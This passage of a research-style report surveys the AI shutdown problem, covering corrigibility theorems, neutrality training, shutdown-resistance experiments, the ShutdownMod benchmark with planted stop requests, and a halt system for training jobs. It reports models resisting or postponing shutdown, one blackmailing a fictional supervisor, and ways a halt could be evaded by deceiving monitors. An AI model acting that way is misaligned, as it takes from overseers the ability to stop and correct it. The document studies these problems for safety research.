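The First Theorem concerns agents that care whether someone presses the button. An agent that prefers what it expects without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six assumptions:

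- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and takes its own later choices into account.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It does not mind shifts of probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
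- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y, and the reverse also holds.

An agent would be safe from this result if it had no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows that an agent will rarely lack a preference if its preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what other options are available. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, in which case the slightest improvement to either would make the agent prefer it. Thornley considers an agent that discovers zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of a given length. This agent must prefer one life to the other in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

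The Third Theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes give up a lot to interfere with the shutdown button. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what other options are available, and that the agent cares only about its success at each step and when it is shut down. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. If it would otherwise be shut down at the next step, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and discover 101 instead. An agent too impatient to make this trade would be less useful.

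Thornley uses the theorems to look for solutions. Designers who want to be sure that an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button must make the agent violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions. In 2024 Thornley found no assumption that designers could clearly drop while keeping the agent useful and willing to shut down. The obvious approach is to train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. But it might learn to avoid only the kinds of manipulation that its trainers punished, and even a general aversion might be too weak to stop it when it has an unusually good opportunity.

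### Nayebi's no-go result and ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a related result for agents that maximise a single stream of reward. The agent lives in a finite world that it can observe only in part, and later rewards count for less. Nayebi adds three features:

- The agent can shut itself down permanently, after which it earns nothing.
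- It can tamper with its reward, fixing it forever at more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
- In some states that people consider catastrophic, it still earns a little more than zero.

No single reward function can make an agent with a shutdown button meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every world of this kind. For example, if ordinary work earns at most 1 point per step, a catastrophe earns 0.1 and tampering earns 2.1, a patient agent will prefer tampering to work, and even a catastrophe to shutdown, which earns 0. The result does not cover an agent that cannot tamper with its reward or one whose designers give catastrophes negative scores.

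Nayebi's solution gives the agent five separate objectives, in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Numerical weights enforce the order. Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Waiting earns 10 points and acting without approval loses 10, a difference of 20. The other scores could favour acting by at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task. That totals 19, which is less than 20, so the agent waits.

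Nayebi proves that an agent with suitable weights meets the requirements for a one-round game, and extends the guarantee to longer tasks in which agents create other agents. Nayebi also shows that the agent will benefit people on average if they reliably switch it off whenever they expect its action to do more harm than good, and if shutting down is not itself harmful on average.

This is progress on definitions, but the one-round agent always waits for a person. Companies will want to replace the person with an automatic check to avoid the delay, and the guarantee would then depend on that check.

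The guarantee also weakens when developers have to learn the objectives from data. For one round, Nayebi proves that

chance of failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × objective error),

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is more than 1, so an objective error of 0.01 gives a bound of more than 4%. The objective error is the largest error over every possible history, and no test on a sample of histories can establish that. If an attacker can modify the agent, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, although people can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

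The weighted total is still a single number, but it now includes points for the agent's own conduct. In Thornley's terms, Nayebi has dropped the assumption that the agent does not care whether it manipulates the button. This leaves Nayebi with a problem that Thornley raised, which is whether trained aversions generalise. Nayebi calls this ordinary machine learning, but MIRI regards it as the main danger.

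### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own solution is to drop completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly an agent's whole life, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may prefer one 10-step life to another because it would earn its user more money in that life. But it has no preference between a 10-step and a 20-step life, however much more it would earn in one of them. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two options chooses at random.

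Incomplete preferences are common. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same score as both mint flavours, whose scores must differ.

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be unacceptable. Thornley replies that competent agents never face a simple choice between running for a short time and running for a long time, because they are never completely certain when shutdown will come. Their actions only change the probabilities of running for different lengths of time. An agent with no preference between those lengths has no reason to give anything up to change the probabilities. In Thornley's analogy, a customer who likes every flavour equally won't bribe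 the ice-cream seller to bias a wheel that picks one.

Thornley illustrates this with a badly misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and then has a 10% chance of a second step, in which it would make two more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of the second step. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing yields 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser resists. The POST agent compares only lives of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip rather than none in a one-step life, and three rather than two in a two-step life. Because allowing is better at both lengths, the agent always allows shutdown, even though its goal is misaligned.

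This approach spares designers from having to teach the agent what people value, or which of its many possible actions count as resistance. But the proof requires that resisting always leave the agent worse off in some way. If resisting has no downside, or comes with a plan that is better for other reasons, the agent may resist. POST also concerns only shutdown, which is one part of corrigibility. Thornley presents it as a third line of defence, in case agents turn out to be neither fully aligned nor averse to resisting shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, have begun training agents to satisfy POST.

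Other papers also conclude that completeness is the assumption to drop. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that people want an agent to refuse to spend resources on either causing or preventing a press of the shutdown button, and that this pattern of refusals implies incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models shutdown as a game in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences. It requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of all other preferences. Non-Archimedean utilities let some considerations outrank any amount of others, much as Nayebi's ranking does.

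### Corrigibility as the only goal

In *0. CAST* (2024), Harms argues that obedience, transparency, caution and willingness to be shut down all follow from one simple concept, corrigibility, rather than being separate rules. Harms thinks an AI could learn this concept fairly well with present methods, at least in familiar settings. Harms also thinks developers should make corrigibility the agent's only goal, because any other goal would give it a reason to resist correction. The agent could still pursue other useful aims as means of being corrigible. In a code planner, this would mean replacing the goal "move the records" with something like "help these people direct and correct you", so that the agent moves the records only because they asked.

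Harms also hopes that being nearly corrigible would be enough, because each round of corrections would make the agent more corrigible. MIRI's argument implies that the agent's drive to get things done would instead make it gradually less corrigible. Harms, who works at MIRI but developed the proposal independently, doesn't know which effect would be stronger.

Harms tried to turn corrigibility into a mathematical measure and later added a note: "My attempted formalism failed catastrophically." The measure would have given an agent an incentive to become incorrigible and take over the world. Harms also found a critical flaw in the idea that nearly corrigible agents would drift toward full corrigibility. One problem is that a small improvement in behaviour may require a large change in the network that produces it. These findings count against Harms's measure and weaken the case for relying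 on gradual improvement, but they do not show that corrigibility is a confused concept. A sympathetic expert missed a disastrous incentive in a plausible definition, which is a good reason to pay other people to attack such definitions before anyone trains an agent on them.

According to the summary of Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal, and nobody had built a benchmark for it or tried it in a training run.

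### Does expected-utility theory describe capable AI?

The 2015 impossibility results and MIRI's button puzzle are about agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the scores they give to possible outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts this way if its preferences meet a few conditions, including completeness and transitivity. If capable AI doesn't have to meet those conditions, the pessimistic results are much weaker evidence that corrigibility research is intractable.

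The usual argument that it must meet them is that other agents can exploit any agent that doesn't. Suppose the person with incomplete tastes in ice cream has mint with chips. They might swap it for pistachio, and then swap the pistachio for plain mint, since they have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. That leaves them with something worse than they started with, and they would pay to get the chips back. An intelligent agent might foresee such losses and complete its preferences to avoid them.

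Thornley replies that the agent could make a plan and stick to it. A person who has given up mint with chips can refuse plain mint afterwards. Designers only need to know whether an agent can do this, and it clearly can, even if some philosophers call it irrational to let past choices influence present ones in this way. The reply succeeds, so an agent does not need complete preferences to avoid exploitation. Training might still push agents toward complete preferences for other reasons.

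Commenters under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* disagree about how far to trust the theory. Critics say it describes people, companies and language models poorly and ignores the resources that computation requires. One critic says that research advanced enough to support MIRI's confidence would consist of about 20 papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different way and describing the ways to escape the theory's conclusions. Defenders compare the theory to Newton's theory of gravity, which remains useful even though it isn't final. A critic replies that physicists know where Newton's theory breaks down, but that nobody has a comparable rule for this theory.

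The critics are right that a proof about expected-utility maximisers is little evidence about language models until someone shows that training turns them into something close to such maximisers. But the theorems still apply to code planners, and rejecting the theory for other systems does not show that corrigibility is easy. As another commenter observed, nobody has shown that making an otherwise capable model exploitable would be enough to make it corrigible.

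Harms accepts expected-utility theory but disagrees with MIRI's confident pessimism. In the same discussion, Harms replied that a corrigible agent might be possible without a major theoretical breakthrough, depending on several assumptions that Harms "would not bet [their] career on, much less the world". So a researcher can reject MIRI's pessimism and still think the approach very dangerous.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

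Thorstad accepts most of Thornley's assumptions but argues that the First Theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting off the pavement but still drop it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing could be harmful. After such a request, an agent that cares about people's wishes would also see a difference between leaving the button alone and blocking it. Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about manipulation would then be false.

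This shows that the theorem alone does not establish a risk of catastrophe. But Thorstad's solution works only if the agent cares enough about what people want, and trusts their judgement enough to think the request is well founded. Corrigibility research is meant for cases where developers have failed to make the agent care, or where the agent is confident that people are wrong. Thorstad answers that an agent can be imperfectly aligned without being so indifferent that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That seems right for many minor faults, but nobody has shown how likely the worse ones are.

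Thorstad also criticises a theorem in Krakovna and Kramár's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). In the theorem, an agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or move to states it never saw in training. Training leaves the rewards of those states undetermined. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a new function that fits the training equally well. If the agent is patient enough, the new function favours staying on. If training were equally likely to produce every function that fits, an agent with nine states it could keep returning to would shut down at most one time in ten.

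Thorstad finds that last condition implausible because models learn general lessons. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This is a convincing objection to assuming equal likelihood, and without that assumption the theorem gives no probability of resistance. But the objection doesn't show which lesson a model will learn about shutdown, so we need experiments to find out.

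Thorstad's last objection is that POST has a high safety tax. In one example, an agent collects coins in a short game that it can extend. Suppose the short game has one coin and the long game has 100. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100. An agent that chooses the length at random averages 50.5, and the loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins.

Thornley would answer that deployed agents are uncertain how long they will run, and so would not choose at random. But they still would not give anything up to run longer, even if their users wanted them to. For example, a delivery robot that treated its own destruction as shutdown would not take a detour to avoid a flooded road. This problem is hard to avoid entirely, because an agent that gives something up to run longer whenever that lets it achieve more will also do so to stop its users from shutting it down.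 Designers could teach the agent when people want it to run longer, but that would require the detailed knowledge of human wishes that POST was meant to make unnecessary.

If Thorstad is right, the theorems are weaker evidence both that corrigibility is unachievable and that research on it needs funding. A funder should consider both effects.

### Three meanings of "intractable"

People who call corrigibility research intractable may mean that corrigibility is impossible for one class of agents, that researchers have failed to achieve it after modest effort, or that they are unlikely to achieve it in time. These claims have different implications for how much to spend on the research.

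The theorems support only the claim that corrigibility is impossible for agents that satisfy their assumptions. This justifies moving money within corrigibility research. For example, a funder might stop paying for new ways to balance U1 against U2 and instead fund work on incomplete preferences or on rewards for the agent's own conduct. Thornley and Nayebi have both taken approaches of this kind, which gave them something to test.

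Failure to solve a problem after modest effort is weak evidence that it is unsolvable. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious research programme could solve the problem, and that a few workshops would fail 80% of the time even if it could. After the workshops fail, the probability that the problem is solvable falls only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.50), or about 44%. If a large programme that would miss an existing solution only 20% of the time had failed, the probability would be 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50), or about 17%. Nobody has run a programme of that size. MIRI's experience should therefore make a funder somewhat less optimistic, but it also suggests that good ideas may remain untried.

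Only the claim that researchers will not succeed in time could justify moving money out of the field, and no theorem supports it. MIRI's estimate that success would take many decades is a judgement based on experience, and it concerns corrigibility that would survive the transition to superintelligence. A method that made the next few generations of agents easier to correct would be worth having even if it later failed, as long as nobody mistook it for a permanent solution.

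Non-agentic AI would also have to be ready in time, and LawZero has not yet demonstrated its design. Lack of time is a reason to move money from corrigibility research to non-agentic designs only if those designs are likely to reduce the danger sooner. A funder who thinks both will come too late has a reason to support a halt, as MIRI does. Harms would also prefer a halt, but still wants research on corrigibility in case developers refuse to stop.

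## What experiments and incidents show about making agents accept shutdown

The theorems don't settle whether ordinary training makes language models resist shutdown, or whether different training can prevent that resistance. Researchers have begun to study both questions in agents that do arithmetic, write software or collect coins in simple games.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI agents, gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. A model got each new problem by running a command. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. These were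 OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025.

Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Explaining that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took priority over everything else.

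Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were unsure which instruction came first. They built a similar but stricter test, in which a model failed if it did anything other than run the command at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed in 7% of 1,000 runs. It passed in 84% when the researchers told it in advance to accept shutdown, and in all 1,000 when they also told it that shutdown took precedence over the maths and that it should keep running the command. Telling it that a newer model would replace it made no difference. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini passed in all of their 500 runs. All three models also complied every time the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths.

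These results are strong evidence against a drive to survive, since a model with one should resist most when it faces replacement, whether or not it has finished its task. They don't show that clear instructions always work. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still have a 5% chance of no failures in 1,000 runs, and the DeepMind team did not test Grok 4.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive, and agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete their tasks. They disagreed that clearer wording removes the behaviour in general, because similar wording had not eliminated it in every model they tested. They also pointed out that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes or produces a given behaviour, so it matters how hard the researchers searched. Palisade says it found the resistance on about its second attempt.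 Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* attributes the resistance to training methods that make models "go hard" at their tasks.

The two teams agree on more than the headlines suggested, and what they agree on is still worrying. An agent can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, as the stamp collector would. They disagree mainly about the remedy. Nanda hopes that developers can state limits in ordinary language and that models will obey them. That would make much of the problem easier, and better models should understand the limits better. Critics answer that developers would have to name each harmful shortcut in advance. An agent that obeys an order not to touch the shutdown script might still hide errors that would make its operators want to shut it down. The maths test cannot settle this, because the instructions named the behaviour that the researchers then measured.

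Thorstad also points out that resisting shutdown in this test harmed nobody, that the study used a single task, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe. But three of the thirteen models resisted about nine times in ten with the original instructions, and operators of real agents will not always give clear instructions.

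### ShutdownMod

A stop request can come from an attacker as well as from an operator. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read (prompt injection), and a well-designed agent should ignore them. A model that refuses to stop may therefore be resisting its operators or protecting them from an attack.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, separated these cases by letting agents check who had sent the request. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The recordings came from three sources:

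- SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix;
- Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands;
- SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents.

Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources. They tried six wordings of a stop request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In a smaller set of runs on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the models had no way to check the request and no description of a trusted operator. The researchers also hid 32 stop requests per model in files and query results, where the right response was to keep working.

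| Model | Failed to stop, SWE-bench | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench | Failed to stop, SWE-chat | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench without verification | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
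| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without verification, the average failure rate across the seven models was about 17% on Terminal-Bench and 7% on SWE-bench. Verification therefore seems to prevent most failures, and it takes little effort to add. But the runs with verification also told the agent whom to trust and reminded it that it could check, so the signature may not account for all of the improvement. On Terminal-Bench, the most common objection from agents that failed was that the request looked suspicious, yet few of them used the check that would have shown whether it was genuine.

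The results for planted requests show that rarely ignoring genuine requests is not enough. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request, but it stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones, so an attacker could have halted its work with a line in a file. Qwen ignored every planted request and nearly half of the genuine ones. Corrigibility requires telling an authorised person from anyone else, and both models seem unable to do this. With only 32 planted requests per model, 20 of them in code files, the exact rankings mean little.

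Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. Such cases made up 61% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates gives roughly 300 cases in 63,000 tests, or about one in 200. Not all of them were defiance, since in 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures that Biyani and colleagues could label, the agent agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. Other agents tried to finish their work first. Kimi verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its completed fix. When another request said the budget was nearly exhausted and told it to stop, Kimi decided to apply its fix quickly before the money ran out.

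Operators who watched only for refusals would miss many of these failures, because most agents that failed to comply on the two benchmarks simply issued the next command. The effect of timing differed between models. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end, when less of the task remained. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it less often treated the request as suspicious.

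The most encouraging figures on tractability come from GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, which failed at most 0.3% of the time in every setting with verification. Developers can evidently build very capable agents that nearly always stop when a verified operator tells them to. The figures don't show how the developers did it, or whether the agents would stop if they had a strong reason not to.

### Training agents not to care when they stop

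Thornley proposed giving agents a more general disposition, which is to have no preference about how long they run. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward scheme meant to produce this disposition and tried it on very simple agents. Cullen and colleagues have since applied the scheme to neural networks that play games and to two small language models.

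The scheme makes an agent repeat the same task many times and pays it less for choosing a length it has already chosen often. In round i, a coin worth c earns

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1;
- n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose its current length;
- k is the number of lengths available;
- m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

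Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in all of its first four rounds. In round five, (i − 1)/k is 2. Another short run would multiply its coins by 0.9², or 0.81, while a long run would multiply them by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. Every round looks the same to the agent, so it can't alternate between the two lengths. It earns the most by choosing between them at random with equal probability. Dividing by m means a long run with many coins earns no more reward than a short run with few, if the agent collects all it can in each.

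Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by how evenly an agent divides its choices between run lengths, using the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of choosing each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0. The game-playing agents scored about 0.75 in games they had not seen before, roughly the score for choosing one length 79% of the time. The language models did better. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had a 99.5% probability of choosing the longer run, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a 79% probability. After one pass through 2,048 practice questions, both were within two percentage points of an even split on new kinds of task, and they still chose the better of two runs of the same length almost every time.

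Cullen and colleagues then tested whether neutrality would keep a model from interfering with its own shutdown. They used 500 new questions that posed the same choice Thornley's paperclip maker faced. Interfering would raise the model's average score by making a longer run more likely, but would lower its score for a run of any given length. Training reduced the average probability of interfering from 62% to 30% for Qwen, and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, interfering was the most likely answer to more than half of the questions for both models. Afterwards, it was the most likely answer to about 1% of them for Qwen and none for Llama.

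These measures have different implications for a deployed agent. An agent that always gives its most likely answer will almost never interfere. But developers often have models choose answers at random according to their probabilities. An agent that interfered 30% of the time would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of interfering at least once in ten independent choices. So the method has greatly improved the models, but it has not yet produced an agent that operators could rely on.

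In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model was given questions in which it could influence a human overseer and so run for longer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. This behavior is closer to the manipulation that Soares and colleagues wanted to prevent, but the model was only answering a question about a described game. None of these experiments gave a language model a real task, tools and a real chance to interfere.

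Neutrality also doesn't cover the copies and successors an agent creates. Asked about the results of Cullen and colleagues, a defender of the method conceded that a neutral agent would create other agents if that helped it in runs of every length. The defender expected that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the original agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them. That would make the copies easier to find, but it doesn't meet the condition that an agent preserve people's control over the systems it creates.

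### What neutrality costs

In games they hadn't seen, the neutral game-playing agents scored 11% higher than ordinary ones with one training algorithm and 18% higher with another. The score is the share of available coins that an agent collected in a run of the length it chose, and it leaves out coins the agent missed by stopping early. The higher scores therefore don't establish that the safety measure improves overall performance.

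Cullen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game. The agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the default shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown by one step and collect a coin worth 4. An agent that always presses the button collects 4, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3. Both get full marks, so the marks don't reflect the neutral agent's average loss of 1. This loss is the safety tax that Thorstad objects to.

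Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they should not pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. The mistake is to ignore that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent similarly does its best for each possible length of run and ignores its influence on the length. The comparison captures the cost well, but the agent ignores this influence by design, because an agent that valued a longer run would have a reason to avoid shutdown.

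Accepting shutdown may make a coding agent only slightly less useful if it fixes a bug in an afternoon, because it seldom has to give anything up to keep running. Machines like the delivery robot, which have to protect themselves, would lose much more usefulness. One result suggests that training can also reduce usefulness more than the theory requires. A neutral agent should still have interfered with shutdown when doing so improved its score for every run length. Qwen did, but Llama had become reluctant to affect shutdown at all.

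Training took little compute. The neutral game-playing agents overtook the ordinary ones on the researchers' score within the first tenth of training, even though they had to repeat each game 32 times. Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from ordinary usefulness, and plan to measure performance without adjusting for length. Until they do, the experiments show that small models can be trained to be neutral, but not that customers would accept the resulting agents.

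### An escape and an external halt

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment in September 2026 and that a kill switch failed. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) also describes an alert that did not lead to the expected stop. Neither account shows that the model was trying to avoid shutdown, so the incident is better evidence about the company's shutdown mechanisms than about the model's goals.

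OpenAI has since built a shutdown mechanism that doesn't need the model's cooperation. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and send the job's identification number to Control Room if they find a serious problem. The next time the job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until service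 returns.

Control Room is a much better switch than a message asking the agent to stop, because the model produces nothing without permission and so can't carry on by ignoring it. For agents that run entirely on a company's own machines, such a system removes much of the need for the agent to stop willingly, which is the part of corrigibility that ShutdownMod measures.

As in the overnight records example, a central halt system can't reach a copy on somebody else's computer or undo what an agent did before the halt. An agent that sends one command per second can send another 35 after someone decides to halt it. Someone also has to make that decision, and an agent can prevent it by deceiving its monitors. The company must also control the machines. Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the highest failure rate in ShutdownMod, is an open-weight model that anyone can run without a central halt system.

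An agent that accepts shutdown and an external off switch give more protection together if they fail for different reasons. If each fails once in 50 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 2,500. An agent that acts to keep itself running will both refuse to stop and look for weaknesses in the switch, so the failures are no longer independent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly lists model alignment alongside sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

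### Applying the results to far more capable agents

Researchers can learn a good deal about future agents from ones that are too weak to escape. They have already learned that a model can resist shutdown without wanting to survive, that verifying a stop request does not guarantee compliance, and that training on simple choices can change behaviour on somewhat different ones. They can also now compare methods quantitatively, which was hardly possible when MIRI held its workshops.

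The results don't show a simple trend with capability. The strongest models resisted most in the maths test, but two of the strongest were among the most compliant in ShutdownMod. The tests differ too much to show whether developers fixed the problem in between. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to prevent its shutdown, as Thorstad recounts. ShutdownMod could not have detected that sort of resistance. The test begins when the shutdown request arrives, so an agent that had manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they tested only goals people had given the agent, not goals it might have acquired in training.

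A more capable agent may also recognise the test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. Their average estimates were 95% for SWE-bench and 98% for Terminal-Bench, but 79% for SWE-chat, about the same as for transcripts of real use. Realistic recordings therefore help make tests harder to recognise, though the judges' estimates are only a rough guide to what the tested model noticed. Palisade Research expects behaviour to become a less reliable sign of motives as models learn to recognise tests, and wants researchers to study the models' internal workings too.

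Good results would be weak evidence against MIRI's pessimism even if no model recognised the tests, because MIRI predicts that agents will look corrigible until they become much more capable. Suppose a funder thinks an agent's acceptance of shutdown is equally likely to last or break down as the agent improves. If the agent would have a 99% chance of passing today's test in the first case and a 95% chance in the second, passing raises the probability that its acceptance will last only from 50% to 51%. Failing would lower it to about 17%, so tests like these can provide much stronger evidence that a method is bad than that it is good.

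Harder experiments could separate the two possibilities better. Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism where the agent can tamper with it, and testing models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Giving such a model neutrality training first would directly test the claim that neutrality is a failsafe for agents with bad goals. Cullen and colleagues have not yet run this test.

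## Dividing a research budget between the two

A funder may have decided how likely each kind of research is to work and how likely developers are to use the results, but those judgements still have to become sums of money. Grantmakers often get there by asking about importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much more of the problem researchers would solve if the field's resources grew by a given percentage. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one extra dollar buys, which is greater when few other people are paying. The three multiply together:

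(good ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase ÷ extra dollar) = good per extra dollar.

The right-hand side is the marginal return. For example, an extra $1 million increases a $2 million field by 50% and a $200 million field by only 0.5%. The money does more good in the smaller field unless that field's importance times its tractability is less than a hundredth of the larger field's. Neglect alone is not a reason to fund a field, because people may have decided against working on it after finding nothing they could do.

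### An illustrative model

The inputs to this model are invented. It can't tell a funder what to spend, but it does show which guesses matter most.

Let s be the share of a fixed budget that goes to corrigibility research, with the rest going to non-agentic designs. Measure benefit as the chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and suppose that

benefit = a√(1 − s) + c√s.

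Here a is what non-agentic research would achieve with the whole budget, and c is what corrigibility research would achieve with it. The square roots give diminishing returns, so four times the money achieves twice as much. Adding the two terms ignores the small chance that both kinds of research succeed.

A rough estimate for a is 0.10, which is a 0.4 chance that the non-agentic design works times a 0.25 chance that enough developers adopt it. The adoption figure is low because the full design probably won't replace mainstream models soon, although a guardrail may well find customers. A rough estimate for c is 0.05, which could be a 0.2 chance that researchers find a method that works on capable agents times a 0.25 chance that developers use it. No theorem gives the 0.2 figure, since the impossibility results cover only certain kinds of agent.

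At the best split, the next unit of money does equal good in either field, so a/(2√(1 − s)) = c/(2√s). Solving for s gives

s = c²/(a² + c²).

With a = 0.10 and c = 0.05, corrigibility research should get 0.0025/0.0125, or 20% of the budget. If c is 0.01, that share falls to about 1%.

Because the formula squares both estimates, modest disagreements about tractability become large disagreements about budgets. Halving c from 0.05 to 0.025 cuts the share from 20% to about 6%. But the penalty for getting the split somewhat wrong is small:

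| Share for corrigibility research | Benefit (a = 0.10, c = 0.05) | Loss compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 11% |
| 5% | 0.109 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.112 | none |
| 50% | 0.106 | 5% |
| 100% | 0.050 | 55% |

Giving corrigibility research none of the budget loses about twice as much as giving it half. Raising its share from zero to 5% recovers nearly three quarters of that loss, so with these inputs, giving the field something matters much more than giving it exactly a fifth.

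A funder who is very unsure about c should use its average, because the benefit rises in proportion to c. If c is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, its average is 0.05 and the best share is still 20%. Someone who thinks corrigibility research will probably achieve little, but might achieve a lot, should therefore give it more than their most likely guess suggests.

The square root is also infinitely steep at zero, so the model always gives corrigibility research some money, however small c is. This result comes from the choice of function, so using the model to argue against ending the field is circular. In real research, the first dollars may do very little, because there are often fixed costs, such as training people for a year before they produce anything.

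### Constant returns, and success that needs both

If returns are constant, the benefit is a(1 − s) + cs, and moving money to the better option always increases it. With a at 0.10, all of the money should go to non-agentic designs even if c is 0.099. Constant returns are unrealistic for a whole field, but they are a fair approximation for a small donor whose gift barely changes the field's size.

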